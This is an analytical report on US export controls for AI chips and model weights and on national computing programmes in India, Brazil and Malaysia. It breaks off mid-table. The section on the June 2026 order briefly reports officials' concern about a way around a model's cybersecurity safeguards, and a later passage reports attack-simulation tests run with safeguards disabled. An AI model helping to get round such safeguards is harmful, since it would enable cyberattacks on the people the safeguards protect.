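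| Embargoed | China, including Macau, and other states under an American arms embargo, such as Iran, North Korea and Sudan | Licence, generally refused |

The middle group included most developing states, as well as Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Brazil was also in this group, although it had been in the least restricted tier of the old computer rule since 1999.

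The bureau said that a country in the favoured group needed government measures against the diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use AI to advance interests the country shared with the United States. The second requirement is vague, and the bureau did not explain how India or Brazil had failed either one.

### What the caps meant in chips

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it rates about 15,800 TPP. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same rating. Like the MTOPS rating of the 1990s, TPP measures only theoretical speed.

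Each country in the middle group had a total cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Officials seem to have counted in H100s, because the rule's quarterly limits for approved data-centre operators are all exact multiples of 10,000 chips if each chip rates 15,825 TPP.

| Provision of the Diffusion Rule | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
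| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Newer chips would have used up the cap sooner. Nvidia's B200 rates about 36,000 TPP, so the cap was equivalent to only 22,000 of them. The cap also did not vary with a country's size, so India had the same cap as Malta.

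But the cap was less strict than it looked. A university could buy 1,000 H100s as a small order, which did not count towards the cap because the bureau counted only licensed chips. A government could also have its cap doubled by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips.

The largest exception was for data-centre operators that the bureau had approved in advance. A company based in a favoured country, such as Microsoft or Google, could apply for a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

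A company based in India or Brazil could apply for national approval, which came with the limits in the last two rows of the table. Chips installed under this approval did not count towards the national cap, and one country could have several approved operators. A single approved Indian company could therefore have installed 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than six times as many as all licensed buyers under India's cap combined. To get approval, it would have had to satisfy several American departments that it was secure and disclose any business with the Chinese government or armed forces.

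The bureau set the operators' limits about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It wrote that licensed buyers in the middle group could develop any AI model "short of the frontier". The rule was thus meant both to stop chips from reaching China and to limit what these countries could build.

### Model weights

The rule also covered the weights of some finished AI models. Weights are the numbers, very many of them, that training adjusts until a model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, and can more easily remove the safeguards its developer added.

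The bureau therefore required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it would generally refuse licences for exports to countries outside the favoured group. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights, and unpublished models no more capable than the best published one. Companies from favoured countries could still store their own models in most of the world if they met security conditions.

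The rule placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet. A hospital in India could have used the most advanced American model this way, but an Indian company could not normally have obtained a copy to run on its own computers.

### The reasons given, and the objections

American intelligence agencies had judged that advanced AI could support cyberattacks, make mass surveillance easier and help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. The bureau argued that sending chips or models to any foreign country, even an ally, increased the risk that a hostile state would steal or divert them. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. But it accepted that foreign users would find valuable uses for AI that American firms would miss, and that American developers might need to build some of their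 largest data centres abroad.

The bureau put India and Brazil in the middle group without accusing either of wrongdoing. It did so because it considered any country outside a short list of allies a higher risk, and because it wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI.

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" the day it was released, and argued that it would weaken American leadership by restricting technology already in wide use. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that countries in the middle tier, including India, Indonesia and Poland, would doubt whether they could rely on American suppliers and would turn to China. Two members of the European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU states differently from others, and said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

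Nvidia and Microsoft stood to lose sales, and the exceptions for small orders and approved operators would have let most foreign customers buy what they wanted in the first year or two. Smith's point about reliability is harder to dismiss, because the bureau had set the caps only to 2027 and would review them annually, while a data centre takes years to plan and pay for.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The bureau said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But it did not remove the rule from the regulations until eighteen months later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long period in which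 companies could not be sure which parts of the rule were still valid.

### Deals between governments

The administration negotiated with individual governments instead of setting general caps. President Trump visited the Gulf in the week of the announcement, and on 15 May he and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for an AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

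If each of these chips rates at least 36,000 TPP, as the older B200 does, 35,000 of them total at least 1.26 billion TPP. One company in the Emirates thus received permission for at least one and a half times the Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole country, though the deal was less generous than this suggests, because an approved national operator could have reached 1.58 billion TPP under that rule by the end of 2025. The bigger change was in how buyers got permission. Any company in the middle group could have applied under the published limits, whereas the Gulf companies got their chips after their governments bargained with the White House and promised large investments in the United States.

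In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 has the same rating as the H100 but more memory. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such applications with case-by-case review. According to the version the government filed with the Federal Register, total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

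### The rule of November 2026

The next rule mainly concerned remote use. A Chinese company that cannot import the best chips can still train its model by renting time on them in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. The chips never enter China, so the rules on shipping them there do not apply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the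 Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The timing was awkward, since the administration released the rule as Trump was leaving to meet President Xi Jinping in China (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026).

**Remote computing.** Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed state. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, so a Malaysian data centre that rented 700 H100s to a Chinese AI company would be below the limit.

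An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between sites. If two data centres share work over a network and each rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers, the total is about 15.8 million TPP and the owner needs a licence. The 1996 computer rule had no comparable provision for clusters.

The control also applies after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts providing that much computing power to Chinese ones. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or stop. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

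The rule's control depends on where the customer is based, and its 90-day deadline applies to data centres already serving customers based in embargoed countries. Some early coverage got these provisions wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described a control on data centres located in embargoed countries and a 90-day deadline for companies with pending chip sales.

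The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau cites a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The bureau warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond by restricting their exports to the United States, adding licence requirements or lowering their status in the American control system.

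Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company or university needs one for the same chips. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent diversion, since American companies are easier for Washington to punish. It also gives American companies an advantage over local competitors and gives Brazilians a reason to rent computing power from them instead of owning the chips.

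A third set of changes affects countries that want to design their own processors. Factories that make advanced chips for other firms must presume that a design is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence, and these now include the five countries. A Brazilian or Malaysian designer would therefore come under American rules even if it ordered its chips from a factory in Taiwan.

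The November rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the caps and the control on model weights. It brought back the narrower country requirements of 2023. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept an exception for companies that manufacture AI chips and equipment, and worldwide American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

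### Where India stands

India is not one of the five countries. It is also not in the groups for which the November rule restored the older requirements, because the United States moved it into Country Group A:5, a list of trusted trading partners, in 2018. As of early December 2026, exporters can therefore normally send advanced AI chips to Indian companies without a licence, and there is no cap on the number.

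However, a buyer in India needs a licence if its ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed state. An Indian-owned data centre also needs one if it would provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The general rules against supplying weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List still apply.

From January 2025 until 19 November 2026, the regulations contained a licence requirement and a cap for India. Removing them was a large formal change but made little practical difference, because the government had never enforced either. India's freedom to buy also depends on staying off a list that the Commerce secretary can extend. If the secretary added India, Indian companies would be in the same position as Brazilian companies are now.

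### Reactions in the five countries

Singapore's government responded on 16 November. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the country took its international reputation seriously and did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The statement did not criticise the rule, and Singapore was discussing its details with American officials.

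The governments of Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not seem to have responded as prominently. The Asian governments had reason to be careful about criticising the US in public. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a booming regional data-centre industry that now faces tighter access to the chips it needs. That industry will need licences from the US government.

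Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington research group, told the Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, 2026) that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had served as transshipment networks. The case of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly arranged deals for $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, offers some support for this. Johnson cites reports that some of the chips may have reached China. Fedasiuk's explanation does not cover Brazil, and the reason for including it is less clear.

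John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, according to Prokerala's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster was more critical, calling some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre projects "contestable". This suggests that companies that served Chinese customers before November may have to defend having done so.

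### The order on two Anthropic models

Five months before the November rule, the Commerce Department had restricted the use of AI models directly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

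Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and there was no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

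The government cited national security but did not publish its reasons. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software weaknesses. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department can send one without publishing a rule or waiting for comments. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that these letters usually concern named customers with possible links to weapons programmes, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The June order took away access to American models over the internet, which the Diffusion Rule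 had allowed because it restricted only copies of the weights.

The dispute ended in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for a limited group, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that the order lasted 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company restored access on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The government had also asked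 OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), researchers at the University of Surrey in Britain, treat the episode as proof of a risk that had been theoretical. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The researchers conclude that access to the most advanced models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

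The episode supports that conclusion, though Anthropic's customers everywhere lost access, partly because the company could not tell Americans from foreigners. A company that had checked nationality in advance could have cut off only its foreign users. The department could still send a similar letter to Anthropic or any other American developer. The removal of the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights in November did not change this, because the June order had not relied on that control.

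## National computing programmes in India, Brazil and South-East Asia today

Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight in June 2026 because they used the models over the internet and held no copies. Many governments now fund domestic computing capacity, partly to avoid that kind of dependence. They often call it sovereign compute, meaning capacity that a state can keep using without another state's continuing permission. How sovereign it is depends on who owns, runs and makes the equipment.

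### The layers a state may control

| Layer | What control requires | If a foreign supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Data centres and electricity on national territory | Existing sites keep running |
| Ownership of the machines | A state body or local company owns the chips | The owner keeps them but cannot easily replace them |
| Operation | Local staff run the machines and decide who uses them | A foreign operator can lock users out at once |
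| Models | A local body holds the model's weights | Users of a foreign online service lose it at once; holders of the weights do not |
| Chip design | Local engineers design the processor | New designs may lose foreign licences and design software |
| Chip manufacture | A factory on national territory can make the chip | Foreign factories can refuse orders, and stocks run down |

A state can control one layer of its computing without controlling the next. India, for example, owned the Cray in its weather centre, but Americans controlled the computer room.

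The layers also differ in how quickly a foreign government can disrupt them. It can cut off an online model within days, but chips already installed keep working for years. In an Indian newspaper opinion article, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) estimates that an AI chip is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight.

### The IndiaAI Mission

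India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion at the time. Computing accounts for over 40 per cent of the budget, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre.

The Indian government invites companies to bid instead of buying most of the chips itself. The winners install chips in their own data centres, and the government subsidises approved users by the hour. By October 2026, 14 companies had won bids, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The data centres are in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute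 Capacity*. India thus controls the three lowest layers, mostly through private companies.

The mission relies on foreign chips, which it counts in GPUs (graphics processing units), the type Nvidia sells for AI. The first round of bidding covered 18,693 GPUs, of which 12,896 were Nvidia H100s and 1,480 were newer H200s, so Nvidia supplied at least 77 per cent. Other bids offered chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. By February 2026 the total had passed 38,000 GPUs, plus 1,050 of Google's own AI processors, according to the government press office (PIB, *Democratising AI in India*, 2026). If the average chip is about as fast as an H100, the whole pool would have fitted within the cap of about 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule set for India.

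The official total may include chips that companies have promised but not installed. By June 2025 the government had approved 34,333 GPUs, but companies had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Expansion has been slower than promised. In February 2026 the minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks" (Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026)). In October his ministry was holding a bidding round for 10,000.

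Users pay about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, which is less than one US dollar and, according to PIB, nearly a third of the global average price. The average winning bid after three rounds was about 115 rupees per GPU-hour, so the government pays the remaining 50 rupees or so.

Even at that price, demand has been weak. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". By August the government had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is about ten days' use of all 38,000 GPUs.

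The figure of 9.3 million hours probably excludes most of the work on large Indian models. At 115 rupees an hour, that much computing would cost about 1.1 billion rupees, but by February the Takshashila Institution had already counted over 11 billion rupees in computing subsidies, more than 85 per cent of it for Indian models.

Unreliable service, as well as price, may put users off. A specialist quoted in the summer by Business Standard (2026) said the mission had not fully solved the problem of making the service reliable enough for researchers to plan around. Researchers who cannot count on a machine may stop applying for it, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether low use reflects low demand or poor reliability.

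In response, the government is likely to encourage the companies to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates, though large sales to Chinese customers could bring them under the American licence rule of November 2026. For the new round of 10,000 GPUs, the government will also buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and allocate it to users as they apply. The state, rather than the companies, will therefore bear the risk that nobody uses the chips.

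Running ten thousand GPUs for five years would provide 438 million GPU-hours and cost about 50 billion rupees at the average bid so far. That is nearly half of the mission's budget and more than it set aside for computing. The ministry may get a lower price for such a large order, and users' fees would recover part of the cost.

So far the mission has spent far less than planned. It spent 0.19 billion rupees in its first financial year. The government budgeted 20 billion for the second year but later cut the estimate to 8 billion, and it has budgeted 10 billion for 2026-27. By February 2026 the mission had received 4 billion rupees in total, or 3.9 per cent of its five-year budget, according to veda.ng, a website that cites an answer to parliament. The 11 billion rupees of subsidies that the Takshashila Institution describes as disbursed had probably been granted rather than paid out, because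 the mission had not received that much money.

### Models trained on the public chips

The Indian government has chosen 20 proposals for domestic AI models. Twelve are for models that handle several kinds of data, such as text, speech and images, and eight are for small language models. The start-up Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released multilingual models, and other companies have released speech and video models.

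These models are meant mainly for India's languages and public services. Construction World reports that some of them beat leading foreign models on regional tests, especially at understanding documents. The Takshashila Institution points out that the best reasoning models still come from American and Chinese laboratories. These claims are compatible, because a model can be good at reading Tamil land records without being good at mathematics.

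The developers keep the intellectual property. The state is due to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake is worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation of $1.5 billion. A stake of that size would not by itself let the government block a sale to a foreign buyer, so India's control of this layer depends on its laws and the company's founders.

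### C-DAC and the National Supercomputing Mission

C-DAC, which built PARAM, now works mainly for the National Supercomputing Mission. The government launched the mission in 2015 to give universities and laboratories more than 70 supercomputers within seven years. Unlike the IndiaAI chips, the machines belong to public institutions.

India's programme missed its target. The Department of Science and Technology's answer to parliament, *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (2025), lists every machine with its date. Three were running by the end of 2019, 28 by the end of 2022 and 37 by December 2025. *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research* (Mehta, 2026) puts the number at 40 in October 2026.

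Most of the machines are small by current standards, with 24 of the 37 on the list below one petaflops. Together they provide about 39 petaflops, less than the peak performance of China's Tianhe-2 in 2013. India chose to spread its capacity among many institutions, which brings computers to more campuses but leaves no single machine large enough for the largest problems. The department was preparing a 20-petaflops national centre, which would be the country's largest.

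The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, which never received its Cray supercomputer, got a 3.3-petaflops machine in 2022. The new machine's speed is about 14 million times the Cray's probable peak.

C-DAC's current line is PARAM Rudra. The centre designs the servers, the network between them, the cooling system and much of the software, and two Indian companies, VVDN and Kaynes, assemble the servers. About 6,000 were in use by December 2025. The processors come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, so India still depends on foreign companies for them, as it did with PARAM 8000. However, it now makes more of the other components locally, including boards and cooling equipment that it can produce in the thousands.

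The government has also ordered its own AI computer, with a speed of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion GFLOPS), for a state data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for training, the machine equals about 1,100 H100s, or 3 per cent of the subsidised pool.

### An Indian processor

C-DAC has been working on its own processor, AUM, to reduce India's exposure to export restrictions. When C-DAC announced the chip, the computing news site Tom's Hardware reported that it could reach the market as early as 2024. The chip would have up to 96 cores, the units that carry out instructions, based on a design from the British company Arm.

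In July 2024 C-DAC was still signing up partners to design the AUM chip. MosChip (2024), an Indian chip-design company, announced that it would design the chip with Socionext of Japan, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would make it on its 5-nanometre process. In December 2025 the science ministry told parliament that developing an Indian processor was "being contemplated" for the next phase of the supercomputing mission, but did not mention AUM. The project may still be under way, but there is no sign that C-DAC met the 2024 date.

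AUM is a general-purpose processor that would run a supercomputer's main programs, but most AI work would still need accelerators like Nvidia's. The government now wants an Indian GPU too. On 4 November 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the information technology ministry, said one would take about 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. That points to late 2028. The ministry also plans to commercialise two existing Indian processor families, SHAKTI and VEGA, which use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions that chip designers can use without a foreign company's licence.

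The AUM project is one reason to doubt the GPU date, and the budgets are another. In October the government agreed to give BigEndian, a Bangalore company developing an AI chip, 1.3 billion rupees (IANS's *Govt extends Rs 130 crore support to BigEndian* (2026)). That would be useful for designing a modest chip, but it is a little over one per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. A new accelerator also needs software that lets programmers move existing work onto it, as C-DAC found when users had to rewrite their programs for PARAM.

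India has furthest to go in manufacturing. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees, almost sixteen times the IndiaAI budget, and three have begun commercial production. The projects include factories for displays and for packaging, which is the sealing and connecting of finished chips. Indian institutions had sent 211 designs for manufacture by April 2026, according to a government factsheet summarised in Prokerala's *India building domestic capabilities from chip design to indigenous AI models* (2026). Seven have produced working chips, and the factsheet gives 12 nanometres as an example of the advanced processes used. A 12-nanometre process is several generations behind the one planned for AUM, and the factsheet does not make clear which of the seven chips came from Indian factories.

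The government openly acknowledges this dependence on a Digital India page, which describes GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country", presumably Taiwan. A finished AUM or an Indian GPU made there would end India's dependence on American chip companies, but India would still rely on a foreign factory.

### Brazil and Malaysia

In July 2024, Brazil's government published its AI plan, with 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) of spending by 2028, more than three times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. But more than half was for AI projects in companies, and only about a quarter was for infrastructure and research. The government also promised that Brazil would have one of the five most powerful supercomputers in the world.

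Brazil's main public supercomputer, Santos Dumont, is in a government laboratory in Petrópolis. Brazil therefore controls the building, the machine and its operation, but the French company Eviden supplied the computer, and its accelerators come from Nvidia and AMD. Brazil's state-owned chip company, Ceitec, has made simple products such as identification tags. Since November 2026, most Brazilian buyers have needed an American licence for advanced AI chips, so the promised supercomputer may now depend on US government approval.

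Malaysia's strengths are its large data-centre industry, much of it foreign-owned, and its long experience of packaging and testing chips. The Malaysian company YTL has built a data centre with Nvidia chips and developed an AI model for the Malay language. In March 2025 the government agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. The deal gives Malaysian engineers a start in chip design, though Arm, a foreign company, sets the terms for using its designs.

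Malaysia also provides the best-known test of Chinese chips as an alternative. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install AI servers with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. Within days the government distanced itself from the project, calling it a private initiative. That same month the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because the chips were probably made with American technology. Malaysia depends on Nvidia, so it had good reason to take the warning seriously.

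Limited supply was another obstacle to adopting Huawei's chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most would go to customers in China. The official had an interest in making Huawei look weak, and the company's output may have grown since. But a foreign government that switched to Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 would have faced legal risk, uncertain deliveries and the cost of adapting its software.

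China is a more realistic supplier of models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights anyone could download. A government that has stored a copy can run it on American chips in its own country, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch that copy off.

### How large the programmes are

The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. They think their public data on some 500 systems cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, but they believe the shares are broadly representative.

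They do not single out India, Brazil or Malaysia, but their figures allow a rough upper limit for India's public pool. The largest system in their data was Colossus, which the American company xAI built with 200,000 chips. The whole dataset covers at most a fifth of the world total, so Colossus cannot have exceeded that share. If the 38,000 IndiaAI GPUs match the H100 on average, they have about a fifth of Colossus's performance, or at most 4 per cent of the world total in early 2025. The true share was probably well below 1 per cent, because the dataset contained hundreds of other systems. It has almost certainly fallen since, as the speed of the leading machines was doubling every nine months.

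| Programme or site | Cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | Computing, models, start-ups and training over five years |
| Brazil's AI plan | About $4 billion | Mostly business projects, 2024 to 2028 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | $7 billion | Hardware only |
| Google's planned site in Visakhapatnam, India | $15 billion | An AI data-centre hub |
| A one-gigawatt AI data centre | Almost $40 billion | Building and equipment |

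Colossus's hardware thus cost more than five times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a one-gigawatt site relies partly on a consultancy's figures. Such a site would use nearly as much power as all of India's cloud data centres, whose capacity PIB gives as 1,280 megawatts.

Google's planned site also shows that location is a poor guide to control. It would be by far the largest AI investment in India listed in the table, but Google, an American company, would own and run it. Pilz and colleagues point out that a computer's location does not determine who uses it either, since many owners rent out capacity over the internet.

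Indices of national AI strength give very different results depending on which layers of the technology they measure. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy ranking of November 2025 put India third. India has many AI developers and is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, focuses more on who controls the technology. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the index, all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China, which together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI.

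In the CNAS index of national computing programmes, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. About 70 per cent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The index concludes that national data centres built to escape American cloud companies mostly replace one kind of dependence on American technology with another. India fits this pattern, and it is also getting a supercomputer built with Emirati money and American chips.

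### Running models or training them

Supporters of sovereign compute usually begin with the danger of losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with American GPS satellites. The possibility that the United States might cut off its allies was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo. The comparison explains the motive well but is weaker on cost, because a satellite system remains useful for many years, while the cost of training the most advanced models has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

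There is also an economic case for subsidising computing. Subsidies let start-ups and universities do work they could not otherwise afford, and give Indian data centres some customers while the market develops. Without them, companies might have little reason to build models for languages whose speakers have little money to spend.

Sahdev objects that India is subsidising computing power, the one input that gets cheaper anyway. He would rather spend the money on data in India's many languages, which foreign companies will not collect for it. He is right about the trend, since according to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Weak demand for the subsidised GPUs also supports him. But a lower price does not help a country that is refused permission to buy, so his argument is stronger against the subsidy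 as industrial policy than against keeping some chips at home for emergencies.

As a compromise, Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without a leading AI laboratory give up on training the most advanced models and make sure they can run good ones. They would keep copies of open models, maintain enough chips to run them for the government and essential services, and train staff to test and adapt them. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that the computing would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. By comparison, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

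The division between training and running exists because the two use chips differently. During training, thousands of chips adjust the same set of weights and must constantly exchange results, as PARAM's nodes did with their neighbours, so they need to be close together on a very fast network. India's 38,000 GPUs belong to more than a dozen companies in several cities and cannot easily act as one machine. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and separate copies can answer different users without communicating.

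Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3. By that measure, the H100s from IndiaAI's first round alone could run about 200 copies, if the private companies that own them have connected them suitably. India may already have enough hardware for what Woodward and Rogoyski propose, but the government would need a way to reserve chips that these companies hope to rent to foreigners.

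An open model would not fully replace the best closed ones. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. But a country whose defenders had only the open model could face attackers with a better one, so Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guaranteed access to the leading models.

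They also acknowledge a political risk. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models. They advise governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a website or cloud company to provide them later.

Chips wear out, even though stored weights do not. If Sahdev's figure of about eight years is right, a country that only runs models must replace all its hardware at least once a decade, and India, Brazil and Malaysia will have to buy the replacements from foreign suppliers until they can make their own. Running models at home would give these countries years instead of days to respond to a cut-off. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly they can find another supplier or design a replacement, and India's experience with AUM suggests that design takes longer than planned.

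## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Critics of export controls often argue that refusing to sell a technology makes the buyer develop its own. Supporters reply that a few years' delay is worthwhile even if the buyer eventually succeeds. The supercomputer cases provide evidence on both arguments. The table compares these cases with the American controls on AI chips for China.

| Item | Stated fear | Refused or conditioned | Buyer's response | Time to a substitute | Imported parts | How the restriction ended |
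|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray for India's weather centre, 1985 to 1987 | Leaks to the Soviet Union, weapons work | Larger model refused, smaller one sold with Americans guarding it | Bought the smaller model and founded C-DAC | PARAM 8000 in under four years | All PARAM processors | Direct US security until 1994, looser limits from 1996 |
| Cray for the Indian Institute of Science, 1990 to 1992 | Nuclear weapons and missiles | No decision on safeguards | Withdrew the order | IBM computer about two years later | The whole machine | Licence for the IBM machine by 1994 |
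| IBM processors for Embraer, about 1989 to 1991 | Missiles, help to Iraq | Approved for civilian use only | Rejected the terms | None built | None | Brazil in tier 2 in 1996, tier 1 in 1999 |
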